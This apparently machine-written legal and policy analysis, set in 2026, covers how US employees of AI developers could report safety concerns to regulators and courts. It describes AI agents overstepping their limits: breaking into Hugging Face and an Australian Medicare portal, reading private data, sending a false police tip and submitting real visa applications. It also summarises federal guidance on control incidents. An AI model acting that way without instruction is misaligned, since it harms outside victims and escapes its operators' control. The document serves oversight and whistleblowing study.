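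Investors who bought shares under a registration statement can sue the company over a material misstatement in it, even if the company made an honest mistake. After the listing, the company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify its quarterly and annual reports. An employee with a technical concern can search these documents for a sentence that the evidence contradicts.

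Statements of fact in a prospectus are the easiest to check. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had hacked into outside organisations' systems, and that one had gained administrator access, changed settings and read a person's private information (NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*). If an employee had records of a fifth model doing the same before the filing, those records would contradict the prospectus, though the SEC would still have to prove that the omission was material.

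A risk factor can also mislead by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had warned investors someone might misuse its users' data when it knew a developer already had. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have taken care to avoid this. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

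Claims about safety practices are harder to challenge. Anthropic told investors that it had strict guardrails and "trusted access" programmes to block misuse of its models (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*), and that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). An employee would have much more to report if she could prove that nobody had assessed a model before its release than if she thought that her managers had assessed it and reached the wrong answer. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company hides facts that undercut its basis.

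The SEC brought such a claim against SolarWinds, a listed software company, in 2023, after Russian hackers had used the company's software to reach its customers. The SEC relied on internal messages in which staff described poor security. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but allowed the claim that a security statement on the company's website was false, because the internal evidence contradicted specific assertions about passwords and access controls. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025. For an AI employee, the case suggests that documents about specific controls are more useful than general alarm, but also that the SEC may drop a claim even after a judge has allowed it.

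Listed companies must report some events between their regular filings. Since December 2023, most have had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and the information on them. In Case C, a company's AI agent has entered an outsider's computer system and management has not told the victim. Unless the agent also compromised its developer's systems, the company could argue that the rule does not apply. Even if the rule does apply, it requires a notice to investors, not to the victim.

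Outsiders can challenge a filing too. In June the shareholder group SOC Investment Group told the SEC that SpaceX had failed to mention the departures of xAI co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). But outsiders learn about departures far more easily than about failed safety tests.

### Disclosing a danger and carrying on

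When SEC staff review a registration statement, they check whether the company has given investors the information the law requires. They do not decide whether the business is a good investment or whether its products are safe, and federal law forbids companies from telling investors that the SEC has approved their shares.

Anthropic could therefore admit to serious risks and still go ahead with the sale. It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that it might develop new models too quickly to evaluate and safeguard them properly. CBS News reports that it also wrote that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If these warnings are accurate and complete, the SEC has no grounds for enforcement over them.

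These disclosures may also make it harder for an insider to bring a complaint. If the evaluator in Case A, who is worried about a poorly isolated cyber test, worked at Anthropic, her concern would be an example of a risk the company had already disclosed, because it had told investors that its agents might break into other systems before anyone could intervene. She would need to find a specific assurance about isolation that her evidence contradicted, just as she would at a private company.

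Some critics think the prospectus was not frank enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concluded from a close reading that Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second prospectus. Both may be right even if Anthropic complied with securities law, which is concerned with harm to investors.

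A statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, on the eve of the listing came closer to accusing Anthropic of deceiving investors. Its signatories alleged that Anthropic had used its reputation for safety to win investors' confidence while retreating from earlier commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. They pointed to a change in February, when Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safety measures. But Anthropic had published that change months before the sale, so investors could have known about it. An insider would have a stronger case if they could show that the company had secretly abandoned a commitment it still advertised.

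Congress built securities law on the theory that informed investors will avoid companies that take foolish risks, or make them change course. The evidence so far is not encouraging for safety. Investors could read more than 90 pages of warnings before Anthropic sold its shares, yet they paid more than the proposed $70 to $78 a share. Outside investors who learn of a danger can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the people who run Anthropic or SpaceX. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep just over half of the shareholder votes (CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*), and Musk held 85.1% of the voting power in SpaceX before it listed, according to Axios.

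### The Facebook and Twitter complaints

Frances Haugen and Peiter Zatko had both worked at listed companies, and both took safety or security concerns to the SEC by alleging that the companies had deceived investors. They had far more documents and publicity than most whistleblowers.

Haugen, a product manager who had worked on misinformation at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research before she left in May 2021. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, each contrasting the company's public statements with what its staff had written. For example, Facebook had emphasised its success in removing hate speech, but staff estimated in an internal document that the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of it. Other complaints concerned Instagram's effects on teenagers. Facebook replied that she had taken its research out of context.

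The SEC has announced no enforcement action over Haugen's complaints, but others acted on her disclosures. She testified before a Senate subcommittee in October 2021. In November, Ohio's attorney general sued the company for securities fraud on behalf of a state pension fund, and a group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram's effects on young people. More than 40 states sued the company in October 2023, relying mainly on consumer and child-protection laws that did not require them to show that anyone had misled investors.

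Zatko, a well-known hacker, was Twitter's head of security until the company fired him in January 2022. That July he sent complaints to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. He alleged that Twitter had misled investors and its board about serious security weaknesses, that about half of its servers ran outdated software, and that thousands of employees had excessive access to its central systems. Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies. It had agreed to pay him about $7 million in a settlement that reportedly barred him from speaking publicly about his time there, except to Congress and in government whistleblower complaints.

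Zatko's allegations led to a Senate hearing in September 2022. As with the OpenAI complaint, the SEC has announced no action, and outsiders cannot tell whether it investigated. Musk, who was then trying to withdraw from his agreement to buy Twitter, added the allegations to his case against the company. He completed the purchase in October and took Twitter private, so it no longer had to file the regular public reports that Zatko had said were misleading.

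## Which other US federal agencies could take the complaint, and where does their authority end?

Several federal agencies could handle part of a safety complaint about a private AI developer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest authority, because it can act against harmful practices even if the company has not lied to anyone. The government's main AI testers work at a Commerce Department centre that cannot order companies to do anything. Employees of companies that sell to the government have further options, and the laws that protect them cover reports of dangers as well as violations.

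### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which applies to private and listed companies alike. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- it causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
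- the benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

A safety complaint usually fits the ban on unfair practices better, because the FTC does not have to prove a false statement or wait for the harm to happen. The people injured do not have to be the company's customers either. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company liable for software that fraudsters had used to draw cheques on strangers' bank accounts. The FTC could make a similar argument against a developer whose agents break into other people's computers.

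The Federal Trade Commission has already treated a failure to test an AI system as an unfair practice. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to look for shoplifters without checking that the system was accurate, and said this led staff to confront innocent customers. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years.

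The FTC can also ask a court for an injunction against a company that is "about to violate" the law, so in principle it could stop the poorly isolated cyber test in Case A. But the evaluator would have to find an FTC lawyer who understood the problem, and that lawyer would have to persuade a judge before the test ran. The order would also have to specify what the company must do. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to adopt "reasonable" data security without defining the term.

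Anyone can report a company through the FTC's website or by writing to its staff, but the FTC Act provides no award or retaliation protection for people who do. The agency has employed technologists in a dedicated office since 2023, but it has no laboratory for testing frontier models. It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule.

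In March 2024, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, wrote to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, and to Microsoft's board about the company's image generator, Copilot Designer. He had found that it produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to innocuous requests. Microsoft had referred him to OpenAI, which built the underlying model, and had later told him to delete an open letter he had posted about the problem. He said he had spent three months urging Microsoft to withdraw the product, and objected that an app store still listed it as suitable for everyone.

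Jones's complaint about the age rating gave the FTC a possible deception case, whereas a complaint about the images alone would only have reported a danger. Within days Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had identified. Publicity probably did more than the FTC to bring this about, since journalists had reproduced his results. The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter but has announced no action.

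In summer 2026 the FTC began investigating the developers themselves, and it confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior official said the inquiry concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. In October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites a source who expected the agency to seek testimony from top executives as well. By early October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI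 Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

This investigation makes the FTC a much better place to report than it was for Jones. An employee of either company can now send evidence to investigators who are already looking for it and can compare it with what the company has handed over.

How actively the FTC enforces the law will depend on its leaders. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews, citing the administration's policy of removing burdens on AI. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on a very different problem from the isolation of a test network. The statement warns that chatbots designed to pursue "ideological objectives" might break the law, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

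### The Occupational Safety and Health Administration

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, inspects workplaces for hazards and separately investigates retaliation claims under more than 20 federal laws.

The first job is to enforce the rule that employers must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to kill or seriously injure their employees. An engineer could report an AI-controlled robot arm that nearly struck a colleague. She could not use this rule to report a model that might help a stranger make a weapon, because the people in danger do not work for the company. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, a state workplace safety agency inspects most private employers in place of the federal one.

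OSHA can fine an employer and order it to correct a hazard. If the danger is imminent, it can ask a court to stop the work. But its inspectors specialise in machinery, chemicals and falls, and have no particular knowledge of AI models.

OSHA also handles the Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaints that employees of listed companies file with the Department of Labor. It investigates how the employer treated the employee, not whether the original warning was right. An employee who wins reinstatement may therefore return to a company that is still running the same system. Congress has not given OSHA an AI safety law to enforce through such complaints.

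An employee has only 30 days to claim retaliation for a complaint about workplace safety, compared with 180 under Sarbanes-Oxley. In workplace safety cases, only the Department of Labor can take the employer to federal court.

### The Commerce Department's AI centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

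The centre's staff are better placed than those of any other civilian agency to understand the evaluator in Case A, but they cannot enter a laboratory uninvited, demand records or postpone a test. The centre has also lacked steady leadership. Lau and colleagues report that its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months.

In October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for developers. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The document recommends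 that companies restrict agents' network access, where possible to a strict list of approved destinations, and route any access the agents need through a monitored gateway.

This gives the evaluator in Case A a federal document to compare with her company's network. It may help her less on who should decide whether to run the test. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says companies should start an evaluation only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. Her managers are satisfied, so they could run the test over her objection and still claim to have followed that part of the guidance.

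The practices also call for companies to share details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA. They do not set up a procedure for employees, and writing to the centre would not by itself protect an employee from retaliation. NIST is still working out how incident information should circulate, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among the subjects for future work.

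The Commerce Department can restrict AI models through export controls. In 2026 it applied them to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI took part in talks in June about restoring access, and the administration later lifted the controls. Commerce therefore has specialists and the power to restrict a model, but the law grants that power for national security and foreign policy, not to resolve employees' complaints.

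### The FBI and CISA

The FBI investigates computer intrusions, and anyone can send it a tip, even anonymously. The main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorisation. The intent requirement raises a problem in Case C, the hidden intrusion by an AI agent. Investigators have a suspect if an engineer told the agent to break in, but if the agent did so without being told to, they may struggle to prove that any person intended it.

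Prosecutors may find it easier to prove a crime in how managers responded to the intrusion than in the intrusion itself. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a felony. He had hidden a large data breach from the agency while it was examining Uber's security. If the company in Case C has received an FTC subpoena about security incidents and deliberately leaves out the intrusion, its managers could face a similar obstruction charge. An employee should mention the subpoena in her report, because it may turn an uncertain hacking case into a more familiar obstruction case.

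Federal law makes it a crime to punish someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. But only prosecutors can enforce that law, so an employee cannot use it to get her job back. The FBI can also warn an organisation that someone has entered its systems, which is the most urgent need in Case C.

Federal prosecutors are paying more attention to AI. The Justice Department announced a task force in November to coordinate its criminal and civil cases, and the FBI is represented on it, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. On 3 December the department issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance programmes. The guidance emphasises limits on what systems may do without approval, continuous monitoring and independent testing, according to STL.News' *DOJ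 AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). It creates no new offence, but once prosecutors have opened a case, an insider's evidence that the company skipped independent testing could influence whether they bring charges.

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps organisations prevent and recover from cyberattacks. It accepts reports from the public and can contact a victim, but it cannot prosecute anyone and has no general power to make a private developer fix its systems. A 2022 law directs CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. This duty falls on the organisation that suffers the incident, which in Case C does not know about the intrusion. The developer does know, but the law may not require it to report.

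The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains a related distinction in the October guidance. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, whereas a control incident originates with the AI system. Case C is both kinds of incident. The binding federal rules mostly cover cybersecurity incidents, while the guidance on control incidents is voluntary.

### Who learned of the 2026 incidents, and when

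Hugging Face itself discovered the break-in by OpenAI's agents. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had carried it out, according to Lau and colleagues.

The Australian government waited longer to be notified. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had gained access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and told the government on 10 September. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* puts the notification at 84 days after the breach, which would date the breach to mid-June.

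For about half of those 84 days or more, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, so no employee could have reported it. Another ten days to six weeks passed between the discovery and 10 September, and a reporting channel for insiders could have shortened only this second delay. TechRadar reports that the false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July similarly went undetected for 72 days.

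No federal statute clearly required OpenAI to notify either victim. Data breach laws generally require organisations that hold the data to tell the people affected. They were not written for a company whose software has entered someone else's system without being instructed to.

In the TechRadar opinion piece, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts about 30 such accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. By his tally, the true number is probably over 80, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party. He complains that the October guidance neglects victims. He has an interest in alarming potential victims because his company sells security services, and the guidance does tell developers to coordinate with affected parties. But the guidance is voluntary, so his concern about late notification stands.

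Visa applications filed by an Anthropic model prompted the clearest federal response. The model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed one application in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department about the applications on 8 October (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

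### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an AI safety accord. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams responsible. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

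On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four senior officials, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC. In the announcement, quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), he said it would coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but he did not mention the companies' employees.

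The day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the task force said that AI companies must disclose such incidents and repair the harm. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step but specified no penalties, Aydogan reports. That is difficult to reconcile with Clayton's statement eight days later, when he used the same incident to explain why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A White House task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies by announcing one, and the task force has not identified a statute that creates this duty.

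Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, is building the system through which companies will report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards. In November, task force officials advised agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage companies to report them. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* attributes this to an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg.

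There is a reasonable case for leniency, since a company that expects a fine may say nothing, but leniency should depend on prompt reporting. A developer would have little reason to come forward if it could conceal an intrusion, wait for an employee to reveal it and then claim the same protection. The officials' advice, as reported, does not settle whether leniency requires prompt reporting.

So far, neither the accord nor the task force has publicly offered employees a way to complain. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) sets out the timetable that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December. The companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired by the company might listen to a worried engineer, but is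 not a government office and cannot offer her protection from retaliation.

### Reports by federal contractors' employees

An employee has much stronger rights if her company works for the federal government. One law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects employees of most federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. A similar law, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers employees of those that work for the Defense Department or NASA. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department awarded the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

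Both laws cover an employee who reasonably believes she has evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". She does not have to show that anyone has broken a law. The laws also cover evidence of gross mismanagement, waste of federal money, abuse of authority and legal violations.

The wording of section 4712 suggests that the danger need not relate to the government contract. The mismanagement must be "of a Federal contract or grant", and the abuse of authority and the violation of law must each relate to one, but the words about public danger carry no such condition. Congress repeated the link where it wanted one, which suggests that it left it out deliberately. Section 4701 supports this reading more strongly, because it puts public danger in a separate subparagraph from everything that concerns contracts.

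An employer would reply that Congress wrote these laws to protect public money and can hardly have meant to create a general safety law for every company that sells software to an agency. This is a somewhat plausible account of what Congress intended, but a court would have to add words to the statute to accept it, so an employee has the stronger argument on the text. She would still be wise to explain how the danger could affect the government's use of the product, in case a judge disagrees.

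The danger must also be specific, so Jacob Coxon's warning about the whole industry would probably be too general. The evaluator in Case A could name the test, the network and the fault, but she would still need to explain why a break-in would threaten public health or safety and not merely a company's data. That would be easier to explain if the network connected to a hospital than if it connected to an online shop.

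To gain protection, she must report to someone on a statutory list:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee;
- an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency;
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress;
- a federal employee responsible for overseeing the contract;
- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency;
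- a court or grand jury;
- a manager or other employee of the contractor whose job is to investigate or address misconduct.

The last entry on the list protects people who raise a concern internally first, which the Dodd-Frank Act does not. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, is not on the list. An employee who takes a technical concern only to CAISI may therefore lack the protection she would have had by telling an inspector general, even one who knows nothing about AI. She can avoid this by going to the inspector general first and asking that office to consult CAISI.

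Inspectors general accept complaints through hotlines and can demand documents from contractors. They cannot order a company to change a model, but they can report their findings to the agency that buys it. That agency can cancel the contract or, after a formal process, bar the company from new ones. The developer could still sell the same model to other customers.

If the contractor retaliates, the employee has three years to complain to the inspector general of the agency concerned. The agency can then order the contractor to reinstate and compensate her. If the agency denies relief or does not decide within 210 days, she can sue in federal court. The contractor cannot make her sign away these rights.

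She should first check which company holds the contract and which one employs her. The Defense Department made its 2025 award to OpenAI Public Sector LLC, a subsidiary. OpenAI could argue that a researcher employed by another company in the group does not work for the contractor, though she might respond that her employer is in effect a subcontractor. Section 4712 also has exceptions for work involving the intelligence agencies, which have their own procedures.

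Congress may soon become a more attractive place to report. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January. A new House caucus on AI safety also intends to respond quickly to incidents, but a caucus has no subpoena power.

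### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act lets a private person, such as an employee, sue a company that knowingly deceived the federal government to get paid. The employee files the lawsuit in secret, and the Justice Department investigates before deciding whether to take it over. A company that loses pays up to three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The employee normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it does not.

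This could be a powerful route for Case B, in which a developer falsely told investors that it had completed a safety evaluation, but only if the developer made the same claim to a federal customer. Suppose an agency paid $20 million for a model on condition that the evaluation was complete, and a court treated the whole sum as the government's loss. Triple damages would be $60 million, and the employee would receive $9 million to $15 million if the department took over the case. The award would be far smaller if the court found that the model was still worth most of what the agency paid.

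Some AI sales would produce almost no damages. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies access to their chatbots for $1. Tripling damages based on that price would do little to deter false claims, although each one could still bring a penalty of more than $14,000.

The employee would also have to show that the evaluation mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this a demanding standard. If officials knew that the evaluation was incomplete and paid anyway, the company would have strong evidence that the gaps did not affect their decision.

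Courts and prosecutors have some experience with technical cases of this kind. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle a claim by a former cybersecurity director, who said the company had misrepresented its compliance with security rules in federal contracts. He received $2.61 million. A false statement about an AI evaluation would raise similar issues.

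The Act also forbids retaliation against people who try to stop a false claim, including by raising it internally, and entitles them to double back pay if they are retaliated against. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the Constitution does not allow private people to bring lawsuits under the Act on the government's behalf, but other courts have upheld the practice.

### The agencies and the three cases

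| Agency or route | Case A: poorly isolated test | Case B: false claim about an evaluation | Case C: intrusion hidden from the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Could seek an injunction, but probably not in time | Could act if the company also misled consumers | Could investigate an unfair practice and demand records |
| OSHA | No authority unless the test endangers staff | No authority | No authority |
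| CAISSI | Could understand the problem but not stop the test | Could test the model if the company agreed | Could receive a voluntary report from the company |
| FBI | No crime to investigate yet | Could investigate if the evidence suggests criminal fraud | Could investigate and warn the victim |
| CISA | Could advise but not stop the test | No authority | Could warn and help the victim |
| Super Intelligence Force | No public channel for employees | No public channel for employees | Plans a channel for companies, not employees |
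| Inspector general, if the company is a federal contractor | Could receive a protected danger report and alert the agency that buys the model | Could investigate if the claim relates to the contract | Could investigate a link to the contract or alert the buying agency to a public danger |
| False Claims Act lawsuit | No claim without a false statement to get federal money | Possible if the company told a federal customer the same thing | Possible only if the company hid the intrusion in order to get paid |

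## Is an employee protected when the danger breaks no law?

An employee is usually not protected when the danger breaks no law. The evaluator in Case A, who thinks her company is about to run a cyber test on a poorly isolated network, can describe a danger but may be unable to name a law that anyone is breaking. California's general whistleblower law does not cover such a report, though similar laws in New York and Illinois might. Federal law protects some private-sector employees who report dangers, but an AI employee generally benefits only if her company works for the government. A Senate bill would extend this protection to AI employees in general.

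### California's law covers only violations

American employers can generally dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, so an employee who reports a danger needs a law that forbids her employer to punish her for it. Most people who work on frontier models are in California, and the most important such law for them is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by the legal research institute LawAI.

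Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local regulation. She can report to a government agency, her manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Her belief does not have to be correct. If she shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

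The evaluator in Case A has no obvious violation to report, because the federal guidance on isolating such tests is voluntary. LawAI describes a more serious case, in which a company releases a model after learning from its own tests that the model can give a malicious user very effective help with making biological weapons. Section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who warned the government unless the release broke some law or regulation. California's newer AI law, SB 53, protects some reports of danger, but only those about catastrophic risks.

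California courts also allow employees to sue over a dismissal that violates an important public policy. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector of aircraft parts said he lost his job after objecting that his company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The state's Supreme Court let his case proceed because federal aviation safety regulations established the policy he relied on. An AI evaluator with a similar complaint has no comparable safety regulations to cite.

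### Devin Kim's case against xAI

An employee can try to get round this limit by arguing that the danger will lead the company to break the law. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, makes this argument in a lawsuit he filed in a California court on 9 June 2026. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts".

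Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. He says he began complaining that December about the lack of resources for safety, both to Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who supervised him, and to Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser. In January and July 2025 he warned that the chatbot Grok could help users make bombs or biological weapons. He proposed strengthening the tests and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. He also studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently, and in August he sent xAI's legal department a report on discrimination in the model.

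On 12 September 2025 Kim updated Elon Musk on this work. Ba fired him three days later, in the week Kim was due to present it to the company's leaders. Kim alleges that Ba had called AI safety "useless" and, according to Hendrycks, kept changing his reason for the firing.

Kim would have to prove these allegations in court. xAI and its owner SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Kim says Hendrycks objected to the dismissal by phone while it was happening, so Hendrycks could be an important witness. xAI's lawyers might question his independence, because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which named Kim as its president the week before the lawsuit.

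Under section 1102.5, Kim has to prove only that he had reasonable cause to believe that xAI had broken a law, not that it had. He cites several laws, some of which fit his warnings much better than others.

Kim's warning about weapons relies on a federal law against distributing bomb-making information to someone the distributor knows is planning a violent crime. The complaint refers to users whose intentions xAI "knew or had reason to know", a looser test than the statute's. A company will rarely know why a stranger is asking its chatbot about explosives. xAI could also argue that Kim was predicting a violation, while section 1102.5 protects people who disclose one.

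His claim about consumers seems stronger. Kim says he believed xAI was misrepresenting Grok to users as safe and unbiased, which would break California's consumer-protection law. A court could compare what xAI told consumers with what his tests found, much as an investigator would in Case B, where a company falsely claimed to have completed an evaluation.

Kim also relies on a provision of California's Government Code which declares that AI systems should not discriminate and that the technology needs guardrails against risks such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. The provision would suit the evaluator in Case A well, but it reads as a statement of principle, and xAI could reply that a company cannot violate one. If the court accepted the provision as a basis for Kim's claims, many reports of danger made in California could qualify for protection.

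The timing may help Kim. He has brought a second claim under section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which requires courts to presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. xAI could still rebut the presumption by proving it had another reason.

Kim says he raised his concerns only with people at xAI. His lawsuit may clarify when California protects an AI employee who warns of a danger, but it cannot show how a government office would have handled the warning.

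### New York and Illinois

New York has protected some reports of danger by private-sector employees since January 2022, and Illinois has done so since January 2025. Both states' laws use the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which also appears in the law on federal contractors. Sayidali and colleagues write that state laws mostly cover violations and name New York as the only exception, but they overlook Illinois.

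| | California, section 1102.5 | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that breaks no law | Not covered | Covered if substantial and specific | Covered if substantial and specific |
| Belief required | Reasonable | Reasonable | In good faith |
| Who can receive the report | Government agencies, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | Public bodies and supervisors | Government agencies, supervisors, officers and directors |
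| Telling the employer first | Not required | Usually required before going to a public body | Not required |

The evaluator would have little trouble meeting New York's requirement to tell the employer first, because she has already raised the problem with her managers. The state also waives the requirement for an imminent and serious danger to the public. An employee's rights generally depend on where she works, and several frontier developers have offices in New York as well as California. Two evaluators on the same team could therefore send the same warning to the same agency, and only the one in Manhattan would be protected by her state's general law.

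Courts have interpreted the phrase "substantial and specific danger" mostly in cases under the law that protects federal government employees. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post in 2003 about the effects of a staff shortage. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm must be, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. In 2010 the same court ruled that the law protected her statement that fewer patrols on a busy parkway had led to more traffic accidents.

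State courts do not have to follow this approach, but it is a good guide to what the evaluator in Case A should put in her report. She can easily show that the danger is close, because the test has a date. To show that it is likely, she could describe the fault in the network and cite the Hugging Face break-in. The seriousness of the harm depends on which systems a model could reach if it got out, so she should list them.

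### Federal law protects some danger reports

Federal law protects some private-sector employees who report a danger that breaks no law, though people often claim otherwise. Besides the protection for employees of federal contractors, the Federal Railroad Safety Act protects railway workers who report a hazardous condition in good faith, and federal mine safety law protects miners who complain of a danger in the mine. These laws are part of a long series in which Congress has protected whistleblowers one industry at a time, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* points out. Congress has not yet passed such a law for AI.

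The National Labor Relations Act protects non-managers who act together to improve their working conditions, so it may give some help to AI employees who raise concerns as a group, as the signatories of the Right to Warn letter did. It offers much less protection to employees who are concerned about the public. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board refused to protect nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because their concern was for the residents and not their own working conditions.

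### Confidentiality agreements

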